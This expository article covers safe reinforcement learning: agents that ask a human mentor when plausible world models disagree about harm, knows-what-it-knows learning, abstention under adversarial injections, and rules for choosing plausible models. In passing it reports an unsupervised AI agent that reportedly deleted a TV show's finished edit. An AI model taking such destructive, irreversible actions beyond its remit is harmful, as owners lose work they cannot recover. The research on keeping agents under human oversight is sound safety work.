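# Deferring to a human mentor when plausible world models disagree about harm

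## Why an agent that cannot undo its mistakes needs someone to ask

Some designs for safe artificial agents let the agent act alone only when it has good grounds to think an action harmless, and otherwise have it defer to a trusted person. They belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose better actions from the numerical rewards it receives. In many versions with mathematical proofs, the agent holds several hypotheses about how its surroundings work and treats disagreement among them about serious harm as a reason to ask. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the arrangement to Clouse, who called it "ask for help" in 1997. Kosoy knew of no earlier proof of how well such an agent performs.

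These designs address mistakes that cannot be undone. A program can learn chess by losing ten thousand games, but one that manages a studio's file server may destroy work permanently the first time it makes a mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to the production server and reportedly wiped the finished season. Most of the examples below use a simplified version of such a server.

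### An agent with one life

At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. The history is the record of everything so far. Nobody restarts the server or restores what the agent has deleted, so step 1,001 begins wherever step 1,000 left off.

A *world model* is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions. For example, one world model of the server predicts that a deleted folder stays in a recycling bin for thirty days, while another predicts that it is erased immediately. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all world models the agent can consider. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows any countable set, including one that covers, roughly, every world a computer program could simulate.

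Each world model ν starts with a *prior weight* w(ν), the probability the agent gives it before seeing any data. After a history h the agent computes the *posterior weight* by Bayes' rule:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · ν′(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν assigned to the observations and rewards that followed the agent's actions, and the sum is over all models in the class. Suppose two models start with weight 0.5 each, and the agent then sees something to which one assigned probability 0.9 and the other 0.3. Their weights become 0.75 and 0.25.

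*Realizability* is the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the class and has positive prior weight. If the server runs a nightly clean-up script that no hypothesis describes, realizability fails. More data cannot fix this, because a hypothesis with zero weight still has zero weight after any update by Bayes' rule.

A *trap* is a situation from which no later action can recover the lost value, such as the loss of a server that has no backup. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an agent's *regret* is how much less it achieved than some reference policy would have. If an experienced editor would have earned 100 points over a month and the agent earned 80, its regret against the editor is 20. Kosoy uses the best possible policy as the reference, while *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy of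 the person the agent can ask.

A *mentor* is a human or trusted policy that can choose an action on the agent's behalf, and each request for it to do so is a *query*. On the server, the agent might query the editor about an unlabelled folder, and the editor might choose to compress it. In these proposals, the mentor usually picks the action rather than just approving or vetoing the agent's choice. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this matters because a person may fail to recognise a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions as dangerous, yet never happen to take those actions when acting for themselves.

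### Heaven or Hell

Trial and error fails in a very simple example. An agent faces two actions it has never tried, and neither can be undone. One gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other gives 0. Plaut and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and an early version appears in Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

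A short proof shows that no learner can guarantee a good result. The first action leads to heaven in world A, and the second does in world B. The two worlds produce identical observations before the choice, so any learner picks the first action with the same probability p in both. Over T steps, it expects a total reward of pT in world A and (1 − p)T in world B. The smaller of these is at most T/2, whereas someone who knew the world would collect T. In at least one world, regret is therefore at least T/2, a bound that grows in proportion to time.

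More computing power does not help, because the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. A prior that puts 0.9 on world A does not help either, because an agent that bets on A loses everything if the world is B. A single query to a mentor who knows the answer removes the problem.

### How ordinary guarantees get round it

Many theorems in reinforcement learning show that regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step falls to zero. These theorems rely on assumptions that rule out problems like Heaven or Hell. One common assumption is a *reset*, which *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines as an intervention that restores the system to a distinguished state. With a reset every 100 steps, the agent can solve Heaven or Hell by trying the first action in one round and the second in the next, then keeping the better one. It loses 100 points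 once, which is 0.01% of what it could earn over a million steps.

Another approach is to assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state, a property close to ergodicity. In such an environment, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter put it, "every mistake can be recovered from". The agent can leave even a very bad state, and a long enough future makes up for the time spent there.

The least obvious way around the problem is to change the scoring, and require only that the agent eventually act as well as possible *from wherever it now is*. Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) studies this standard, called asymptotic optimality, and acknowledges that an agent that enters a trap it can never leave still counts as optimal, because no policy would do better from there. Hutter had earlier defended a similar way of counting, in which the fatal choice is one wrong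 decision instead of T lost rewards. He thought this fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly. This is a reasonable way to judge the agent, but it does not protect the server's owner from the loss.

Asymptotic optimality also requires an agent to explore traps, since they might contain hidden treasure, as Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Cohen, Catt and Hutter built on this observation to prove a theorem about agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. If the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. When that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

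The proof depends on a lemma that the agent must try everything again and again. If it stopped trying some course of action, it would neglect a possible world that has been identical to the true one so far but in which one more attempt brings maximal reward forever. If destruction stays accessible, each attempt at the course leading to it destroys the agent with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0. The chance of surviving n attempts is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

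Simple methods have the same defect. Kosoy notes that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. In a world with one safe action and one fatal one, an agent that chooses at random on 1 percent of its steps has a 0.5 percent chance of taking the fatal action on each step. Within 1,000 steps, the chance that it has taken the fatal action is above 99 percent.

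Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that training in a simulator or laboratory, where errors do little harm, cannot prepare a sufficiently general agent for every situation it will meet in the real world. Kosoy objects to writing down every forbidden outcome in advance because much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalise, so it is easier to consult a person when the need arises than to put everything that person knows into a specification.

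### Four world models and three rules

A mentor is useful only if the agent can tell when to ask for help. Suppose the agent must free space on the server and finds a large unlabelled folder. It can delete the folder, compress it or leave it alone. Four world models remain plausible given the data so far. The table gives each model's posterior weight and the long-run value, in points, that it predicts for each action.

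| What the folder holds | Weight | Delete | Compress | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates of files kept elsewhere | 0.45 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Scratch files that the software can rebuild | 0.30 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Old drafts that editors sometimes open | 0.15 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| The only copy of a finished season | 0.10 | disaster | 5 | 0 |

An agent that follows the most likely model looks only at the top row. It deletes because 10 is more than 6, and it would do so however terrible the disaster in the bottom row. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, sees the same weakness in standard training methods, which tend to settle on one explanation of the data and ignore others that fit equally well. A system trained this way can be confidently wrong about harm.

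Averaging over all four models does better, but how much better depends on the penalty the designers assign to the lost season. Compressing is worth 5.75 points on average. Deleting is worth 8.1 points minus a tenth of the penalty. If the penalty is 20 points, deleting averages 6.1 and the agent deletes; if it is 50, deleting averages 3.1 and the agent compresses. The two options break even at a penalty of 23.5. An agent that averages is therefore safe only if both the weights and the penalty are about right, and designers are least likely to have set a penalty for an outcome nobody has foreseen.

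The remaining rule is to ask whenever a plausible model predicts disaster from the action the agent would otherwise take. For now, "plausible" means a weight of at least 0.05. The bottom model qualifies, so the agent queries the editor, and no one has to assign a value to the loss. An editor who knows what the folder holds will delete it if it contains duplicates, in which case the query has only taken a minute, or compress it if it contains the season, which then survives.

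Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue for this kind of caution in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. If the committee's predictions are averaged, the other members can outweigh the correct one. But the highest probability of harm given by any member is never lower than the correct member's. The case for caution is stronger when an agent repeats a risky action. If one unlabelled folder in ten holds the only copy of something, an agent that deletes 25 of these folders destroys at least one only copy with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent.

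Without a mentor, however, a cautious agent can miss out on reward. It could refuse any action that would be disastrous under some plausible model and take the best of the rest. Here it would compress, giving up as many as 4 points each time, and it might never find out that deleting was fine. Bengio and colleagues saw an extreme form of this in a simulated game with ten actions, where too high a reward set off a fatal explosion. They compared filters that blocked actions by their predicted risk. A filter that counted a very wide range of hypotheses as plausible blocked almost everything, which kept both deaths and reward low. With intermediate settings, this filter performed much like one that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game had no mentor, so the episode ended when the filter rejected every action. Cohen and Hutter give a mentor to their pessimistic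 agent, which plans for the worst plausible world, because pessimism discourages exploration.

The asking rule also has weak points. If the bottom model had a weight of 0.01, it would fall below the cutoff and the agent would delete without asking. A lower cutoff would include that model, but it would also admit stranger hypotheses, and if there are enough of those, at least one usually predicts disaster from any action. If no model in the class allows for the possibility that the agent is deleting the only copy, the agent deletes under all three rules.

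### Three demands at once

A proposal for such an agent has to deliver little harm, few queries and performance worth having, and it has to deliver them together.

An agent that cannot undo its mistakes has to keep total harm small over its whole life. A low average is not enough, because one fatal error in a million steps is an excellent error rate but still causes a loss the agent cannot undo. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total probability of catastrophe to approach the mentor's, whereas ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step approach zero.

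An agent may keep querying its mentor forever, as long as the queries become less frequent. If the total number of queries grows as the square root of time, the agent asks about 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and about 1,000 times in its first million, so the rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Good performance usually means low regret relative to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues (2025) keep queries and regret as separate objectives because it is unclear how many queries a given reduction in regret is worth.

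An agent that always asks meets two of the demands without any learning, because it does whatever the mentor does and so causes no more harm than the mentor would and has no regret against the mentor. But it saves the mentor no work. Plaut adds in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that constant supervision becomes impractical as the number of deployed systems grows, and that human reactions may be too slow to check every action. The agent also performs only as well as the mentor. Kosoy's guarantee requires a mentor who avoids traps and has some minimum chance of picking the best action, so a mentor who chooses at random can qualify where every action is safe. An agent that always deferred to such a mentor would fall short of the best policy by a constant amount at every step.

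An agent that never acts won't delete any folders and never has to ask for help, but it also earns no reward and doesn't learn what would have happened had it acted. This approach also relies on inaction being safe, which is true when the agent is deciding whether to delete a folder but not when it is driving a car in the fast lane.

Being allowed to ask is not enough to avoid both of these extremes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, in general, an algorithm that queries its mentor less and less often over time is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor could avoid one with certainty. An agent that meets all three demands therefore needs a further assumption that lets it apply the mentor's answers to situations in which it did not ask.

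## Answering only when every surviving hypothesis agrees: knows-what-it-knows learning

An agent can apply a mentor's answers to new situations if it knows that the truth lies in a limited class of hypotheses. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far, and trusts a prediction only when all of them agree on it. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) develops a theory of knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learners, which must either predict accurately or output "I don't know". Before each action, an agent with a mentor can use such a learner to predict whether the action would do harm, such as destroying files. The agent goes ahead if the prediction is "harmless", and asks the mentor if the output is "I don't know".

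### The protocol

In KWIK learning, the hypothesis class H is a set of functions from inputs to outputs, each called a hypothesis. The learner receives H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks the true function from H, so the definition assumes realizability. Each round has four steps.

1. The environment chooses an input, which may be the least helpful one possible.
2. The learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know".
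3. Any answer must lie within ε of the true output. A single answer outside that range makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
4. If the learner said "I don't know", it observes the true output, possibly with noise. If it answered, it observes nothing.

The learner may say "I don't know" at most B(ε, δ) times, however long the run lasts. Li and colleagues want this limit to grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H.

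Most learning theory is less strict than KWIK. In PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, the learner trains on labelled examples from a fixed probability distribution and then predicts on new inputs from the same distribution. KWIK learning assumes nothing about the inputs, because an agent's own behaviour affects which inputs it sees next. An agent that clears old drafts off a server today will find different folders tomorrow. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the case in which a mistake has an infinite penalty and an abstention (a refusal to predict) has a finite one, setting aside the rule about when the learner sees the true output.

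A mentor may tell the agent less than this protocol assumes. A KWIK learner that says "I don't know" then learns the true output, for example that a command would have destroyed files. But if the mentor just chooses another command, the agent can't tell whether the first one was dangerous or only less useful.

### Enumeration

Li and colleagues give a simple algorithm, called enumeration, for a finite hypothesis class H when observations are noiseless. The learner starts with all of H. If every surviving hypothesis predicts the same output for an input, the learner gives that answer. If the predictions differ, it outputs "I don't know", observes the true output and removes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

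This learner never makes a mistake, because the true hypothesis always survives and the learner answers only when all survivors agree. It also makes at most |H| − 1 queries. It queries, by saying "I don't know", only when at least two survivors disagree. The true output can match at most one of those two predictions, so each query removes at least one hypothesis, and after |H| − 1 removals only the true hypothesis is left.

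Li and colleagues illustrate the reduction in queries with a bar with n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain other customer is there to keep the peace. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group of customers might have to ask about all 2ⁿ groups, which is more than a million for 20 customers. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 379 queries.

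Some infinite classes also have small bounds. If the output is the distance from the input to an unknown point in the plane, three queries are enough, since three circles whose centres do not lie on one line meet in at most one point. A designer who is unsure which class contains the true hypothesis can run k KWIK learners side by side, one per class. The combined learner outputs "I don't know" whenever one of them does or two of them disagree, and drops any learner whose answer was wrong. Without noise, the number of queries is at most the sum of the learners' separate bounds plus k − 1.

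### What noise costs

Enumeration relies on one observation being enough to refute a hypothesis. If outputs are probabilities, the learner sees only what happened, and a single outcome rarely refutes anything. The simplest case is a coin with an unknown chance of heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations strays from its true value, the learner needs

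(1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

observations to estimate that chance to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If it could observe the chance itself, one query would do.

For an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives 185 observations. Rare disasters require far more. If a command destroys the server once in a thousand uses, the learner needs about 1.8 million observations to estimate that risk to within 0.001 at the same confidence. A mentor who has never seen the command fail cannot supply these observations, and someone would have to run the command to collect them.

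Noise also increases the number of queries when the output is a weighted sum of d known quantities. Without noise, d queries are enough to find the weights. With noise, the algorithm that Li and colleagues describe has a query bound of order d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms, where ε is the accuracy. For ten quantities and an accuracy of 0.1, that is 10 million queries instead of 10, although constants and logarithms would change the figure. The algorithm also checks how many earlier examples lie close to the new input, and later work on asking in unfamiliar situations relies more heavily on this idea.

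### One fatal command

Suppose the server accepts n commands that the agent has never tried, and exactly one of them destroys everything. The agent then has n hypotheses, one for each command that might be the fatal one. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses a class with this structure to show how much harder KWIK learning can be than learning from mistakes.

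A learner allowed one mistake never has to ask. It predicts "harmless" for every command until a prediction turns out wrong, which identifies the fatal command. A KWIK learner can't do this, because any command it hasn't asked about might be the fatal one. If the fatal command comes up last, the learner asks about the other n − 1 first and identifies the last one by elimination. With 1,000 commands, that takes 999 questions. If the commands come up in random order, the learner averages about 500 questions.

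If an agent acts on the predictions of the learner that never asks, the one mistake destroys the server. A *mistake bound*, a limit on the total number of wrong predictions, therefore does not guarantee safety.

For yes-or-no hypotheses, the *Littlestone dimension* gives the best possible mistake bound. It is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. The adversary chooses each input and may declare any prediction wrong, as long as some hypothesis in the class still fits all the declared answers. The dimension is also the depth of the largest complete binary tree of inputs in which every path of yes and no answers fits some hypothesis. The class with one fatal command has dimension 1, because the answer "yes, this one is fatal" leaves a single hypothesis, after which the learner need not make any more mistakes.

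The Littlestone dimension of a finite class H is at most log₂|H|. A learner that always follows the majority of surviving hypotheses removes at least half of them with each mistake. With a million hypotheses, it makes at most 19 mistakes, while enumeration may need 999,999 queries.

The gap can be large even for classes that are easy to describe. Li and colleagues give the example of rules that hold only when every condition in some subset of n yes-or-no conditions is met. A learner can find the right rule with n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need a number of queries that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2). For 40 conditions, this means 41 mistakes compared with on the order of a million queries. The opposite gap cannot occur, because any KWIK learner can guess whenever it would say "I don't know" and so make no more mistakes than its query bound.

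Some simple classes have no finite bound of either kind. Suppose a file transfer crashes the server if it exceeds some unknown size between 0 and 1 terabyte. An adversary can keep presenting the midpoint of the remaining range and declare each prediction wrong. The range halves every time but never disappears, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. A KWIK learner given the same inputs would ask forever.

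*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the KWIK requirement of complete certainty too strong. That complaint is fair for a spam filter, where an occasional error does little damage, but less convincing for the server, where a lower standard means sometimes running the fatal command.

### Exploration turned round

Li and colleagues wanted learners that could detect what they had not yet learned, so that agents could explore it. They built on R-MAX, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. R-MAX treats an action in a given state as known once the agent has tried it often enough to predict its effects. It assumes that every unknown action leads to the highest possible reward, so the agent tries it. Each attempt supplies data, and because the number of unknown actions is limited, the agent acts badly on only a limited number of steps.

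A route-finding example shows the benefit. An agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal by one of three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It tries the middle route and observes a total cost of 13. Ordinary regression can fit this observation with weights that predict a cost of 14 for each of the other two routes. The agent then takes the middle route forever, even though the top route has a cost of 12. A KWIK learner detects that it can't work out the cost of one stretch of the top route from its features and the data so far. It provisionally assumes that this stretch has zero cost, tries the top route and discovers that it has the lowest cost.

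If that stretch had been a trap, the agent would have entered it for the same reason. On the server, R-MAX would assign every untried command the highest possible value and keep trying them until it ran the fatal one. A safe agent must also recognize what it doesn't know, but it has to treat the unknown as possibly disastrous and ask the mentor.

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) follows this principle. Its prior allows that any event it has never seen could bring the lowest reward from then on. When such an event occurs, this possibility can lower the agent's estimate of its future reward enough for a mentor to take over. The number of steps on which the agent defers for safety stays below a constant, while the number on which it defers to learn from the mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3) over a lifetime of T steps. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies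 an agent that has no mentor and does nothing when an input looks too unfamiliar.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues asked how many queries a learner saves if it may make k mistakes. In their version, the learner sees the true answer in every round, even when it makes a prediction. If k = 1, the learner counts the surviving hypotheses in the minority on each input. If there are fewer than √|H|, it predicts the majority's answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

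Before the first mistake, each query removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so the learner makes at most √|H| queries. A mistake leaves only the minority, fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and enumeration then needs fewer than √|H| further queries. The total is at most 2√|H|, and a more careful choice of cutoff lowers it to about √(2|H|). For a million hypotheses, allowing one mistake cuts the bound from 999,999 queries to about 1,414.

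If k mistakes are allowed, the bound is (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)) queries, or 300 for two mistakes and 60 for five. Sayedi and colleagues connect the problem to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break.

This learner asks fewer questions because it ignores small minorities of hypotheses, which is dangerous if one of them is right about a disaster. If one command among many is fatal and each hypothesis considers a different command fatal, only one hypothesis objects to each new command. A learner allowed one mistake therefore never asks, and makes that mistake on the fatal command. The bound would be useful for safety only if designers could ensure that the permitted mistakes were harmless.

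Li and colleagues left open whether a single "dimension" could characterise how hard a class is to KWIK-learn, as the Littlestone dimension does for mistake-bound learning. Zhang and Chaudhuri proposed such a measure in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016). It measures how many abstentions a learner needs to keep its mistakes within a given limit.

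### When the truth is outside the class

When the true function is not in H, the KWIK definition still requires the limit on queries to hold but no longer requires the answers to be accurate. A learner can therefore stop querying as required and still give wrong answers.

Suppose the agent believes that exactly one of ten commands is fatal, but the third and the seventh both are. It asks about the first three and learns that the third is fatal. Only one hypothesis now survives, under which all the other commands are safe. When the seventh comes up, the learner answers "harmless" and the agent runs it. A KWIK learner observes outputs only when it asks, and it never asks when only one hypothesis survives, so it could not have discovered the error beforehand.

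*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes the realizability assumption. In this "agnostic" setting, the true function may lie outside the hypothesis class, but the learner knows a number Δ such that some hypothesis in the class is within Δ of the truth (*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, 2021).

A learner that knows Δ can use a slightly modified form of enumeration. It keeps each hypothesis whose predictions have been within Δ of every observed output. If the survivors' predictions for a new input span at most 2Δ, it answers with the midpoint. The good hypothesis is among the survivors, so the answer is within Δ of its prediction and within 2Δ of the truth. If the predictions span more than 2Δ, the learner asks for the true output. That output can't be within Δ of both the highest and the lowest prediction,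 so each query eliminates at least one hypothesis. In a finite noiseless class, the learner still makes at most |H| − 1 queries, but its answers can be off by up to 2Δ.

But this argument fails if the designers set Δ too low, because the learner may then discard its best hypothesis. It also doesn't help with yes-or-no questions when the best hypothesis is right about most commands and wrong about a few, since a wrong answer to such a question is as far from the truth as possible. Szita and Szepesvári proved that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still yields an efficient reinforcement learner. They also found that learning can be much slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems.

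### Abstaining when some inputs are ordinary

A KWIK learner must handle the least helpful inputs possible, so it fails even on the problem of an unknown crash size. In 2023, Goel and colleagues introduced a model in which an adversary chooses only some of the inputs. The rest, called *clean* inputs, are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The adversary may insert as many inputs as it likes, and the learner never finds out which are which. The learner can predict or abstain, and in the basic version it sees the true label afterwards either way. It is penalized for every mistake, but for abstaining only on clean inputs.

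The results depend on the *VC dimension* d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypotheses in the class can label in every possible way. The crash-size problem has VC dimension 1, because no hypothesis labels a small transfer as crashing the server and a larger one as not crashing it. A class can therefore have VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that can do very well if the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs. In the case of crash sizes, let p be the probability that a clean transfer falls in the range of sizes about which the surviving hypotheses disagree. The learner tracks 1 + bp, where b is a number the designers choose. For each new transfer, it computes what this quantity would become under each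 label. If both labels would leave it above three quarters of its present value, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the larger value.

Each mistake then reduces the quantity by at least a quarter. Since it starts at no more than 1 + b and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most log(1 + b)/log(4/3). If b is a million, the limit is 48 mistakes.

The learner rarely abstains on clean inputs. Any transfer size splits the disputed range in two, and at least one part has probability p/2 or less. Both labels can leave the quantity above three quarters of its value only if 1 + bp/2 > ¾(1 + bp), which requires p < 1/b. The learner therefore abstains only when a clean input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling in the disputed range. Over a million rounds, it abstains on fewer than one clean input on average. For a general class, Blanchard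 and colleagues prove limits of d·log(1 + b)/log(4/3) mistakes and 2T/b expected abstentions on clean inputs in T rounds.

Without knowledge of the distribution, the errors grow much faster. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that even for some classes of VC dimension 1, every learner's expected total of mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs grows at least as fast as √T. The proof amounts to repeating the fatal-command problem many times.

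One example has 10,000 rounds in 100 blocks of 100. Each block has its own set of 100 possible inputs, exactly one of which has the label "yes". The adversary picks one block at random to be clean and inserts all the others, and the learner cannot tell which block is clean. If the learner abstains, the round has a 1-in-100 chance of being clean. If it predicts "no" before it has seen the block's "yes", its chance of being wrong is also on the order of 1 in 100. Whatever it does, its expected errors over 10,000 rounds are on the order of 100.

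*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension when the learner doesn't know the distribution. The best available balance left both kinds of error growing at about T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues then improved this result for an *oblivious* adversary, one that fixes its inputs in advance. For any r with 0 ≤ r < 1, their learner makes on the order of T^r mistakes and, in expectation, on the order of d·T^(1−r) clean abstentions. They also proved that no learner can improve on this trade-off for every class by more than a constant factor.

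At r = 0, the number of mistakes stays below a constant, but the upper bound on clean abstentions grows linearly with time. The lower bound confirms that this is unavoidable. For some class of VC dimension d, any learner that abstains on at most 1/32 of all rounds in expectation, counting only clean abstentions, makes at least d/32 mistakes in expectation against some adversary. For d = 1, this is at least one mistake per 32 runs on average, which would be far too many if each mistake destroyed a server.

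Constant factors also matter when the aim is to avoid even one mistake. The theorems establish how fast the errors grow, but leave a wide range for how many there will be. For a million rounds and d = 1, the setting that balances the two kinds of error guarantees at most about 6,900 mistakes, while the proved minimum for a learner with 1,000 expected clean abstentions is about one.

An *adaptive* adversary chooses inputs in response to the learner's behaviour, which is closer to the situation of an agent whose actions change its surroundings. Against such an adversary, Blanchard and colleagues have a nearly matching trade-off only for classes with additional structure. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, their bound on mistakes over T rounds contains an extra term of order p⁵·(log T)⁵. With two dimensions and a million rounds, that term is about 16 million if the constant is 1. A learner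 can't make more mistakes than there are rounds, so the bound would be uninformative until T was far larger.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops the assumption that any hypothesis is correct and lets the adversary choose the labels too. The algorithm uses *brackets*, pairs of functions that enclose a hypothesis from below and above. A bracket answers where its two functions agree and abstains where they differ, much as enumeration does with a set of hypotheses. The learner abstains throughout an initial block, then builds brackets from the inputs it has seen. In each later round, it follows one bracket chosen at random, giving less weight to those that have made mistakes.

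For suitable classes, including linear classifiers and some neural networks, a learner can keep both clean abstentions and excess mistakes from growing faster than about T^(2/3) over T rounds, even against an adaptive adversary. Excess mistakes are those beyond what the best hypothesis in the class would have made. If that hypothesis is wrong in 1 percent of a million rounds, the learner's first 10,000 mistakes are not excess.

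The guarantees rest on different assumptions about where inputs come from and what the learner sees.

| Work | Source of inputs | True labels or outputs | When the learner sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Any sequence | Follow a hypothesis in the class | Only after "I don't know" |
| Sayedi and colleagues | Any sequence | Follow a hypothesis in the class | Every round |
| Szita and Szepesvári | Any sequence | Lie near a hypothesis in the class | Only after "I don't know" |
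| Blanchard and colleagues | Clean draws mixed with inserted inputs | Follow a hypothesis in the class | Every round, or only after a prediction |
| Montasser | Clean draws mixed with inserted inputs | Arbitrary | Every round, or only after a prediction |

The version in which labels appear only after a prediction reverses the KWIK rule. It suits a system that rejects suspicious inputs and never learns what they were, but not an agent whose mentor answers its questions. The 2026 theorems also don't limit the total number of queries to the mentor, because abstentions on inserted inputs aren't counted. If 500,000 of a million inputs are inserted, the agent could query the mentor about all 500,000.

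Enumeration limits the total number of questions, but only for a finite class in which a single answer can refute a hypothesis. A single observation rarely refutes a world model that predicts probabilities. If a model gives a deletion a 10 percent chance of destroying the only copy and nothing is lost, the model's posterior weight falls slightly but does not reach zero. An agent that waited for all such models to agree might keep asking the mentor forever, so it needs a rule for when a model is unlikely enough to ignore.

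## Which world models count as plausible, and the bound on harm that follows

An agent can ignore any world model whose posterior weight falls below a threshold, rather than wait forever for noisy evidence to eliminate it. The remaining models form the *plausible set*, which the agent guards against.

### Two thresholds

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent ranks all world models by posterior weight and adds them to the plausible set, most likely first, until their combined weight exceeds β, the *pessimism level*. A β closer to 1 makes the agent more cautious. In the unlabelled folder example, the four models had weights of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. With β = 0.8, the agent takes the first three and ignores the model in which the folder holds the only copy of a season. With β = 0.95, it takes all four.

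Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, introduced a different rule for models of a mentor's behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues applied it to world models. The agent ranks the models in the same way, but keeps the nth one only if

wₙ ≥ α · (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w₁ is the largest posterior weight, w₂ the second largest, and so on. The number α is the *plausibility threshold*, and a smaller α makes the agent more cautious. In the folder example, the four models' weights are 100, 40, 17 and 10 percent of the running total, which includes the model's own weight. An α of 0.05 keeps all four models, and an α of 0.12 drops the last.

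For any α between 0 and 1, the set is finite even if the hypothesis class is infinite, because each further model the agent keeps multiplies the running total of weights by at least 1/(1 − α), and that total can't exceed 1. If the top model has a weight of 0.45 and α is 0.05, the set has at most 16 members.

The β rule keeps every model whose weight is above 1 − β, and the α rule keeps every model whose weight is above α. With β = 0.95 and α = 0.05, these levels are the same, but the β rule can keep far more models. Suppose one model has a weight of 0.5 and 500 others have 0.001 each. The β rule keeps the top model and 451 of the others to bring the total weight above 0.95. The α rule keeps only the top model, because 0.001 is much less than 5 percent of the running total.

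The α rule never includes a model that the β rule leaves out. If the β rule leaves a model out, the models above it have a combined weight of more than 0.95, so its own weight is below 0.05, and it would need more than 0.05 to satisfy the α rule. The α rule therefore protects the same models with a set that is never larger, which matters because each extra model could cause false alarms.

### Why the true model probably stays in the set

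A plausible set is useful only if it contains the true model. Unlikely observations can lower the true model's posterior weight, but the weight probably never falls very far. The proof assumes realizability and tracks the inverse of this weight. Bengio and colleagues call the inverse W, so a weight of 0.25 gives a W of 4.

Suppose the true model has a weight of 0.25 and a single rival has 0.75. The agent is about to run a command that fails with probability 0.2 according to the true model and 0.6 according to the rival. If the command fails, Bayes' rule lowers the true model's weight to 0.1, so W rises to 10. If it succeeds, the weight rises to 0.4 and W falls to 2.5. Since the true probability of failure is 0.2, the expected value of W after the command is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4, the same as before.

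This is no coincidence. Let T(z) be the probability that the true model gave to an observation z, and let M(z) be the average probability that all the models gave to it, weighted by their posterior weights. Bayes' rule multiplies W by M(z)/T(z). The observation z occurs with probability T(z), so the expected new value is

Σ T(z) · W · M(z)/T(z) = W · Σ M(z) ≤ W

The sum runs over the observations that are possible under the true model. The probabilities M(z) add up to at most 1, so W does not rise in expectation, which makes it a *supermartingale*. The argument holds regardless of what the agent did earlier or how the observations are related.

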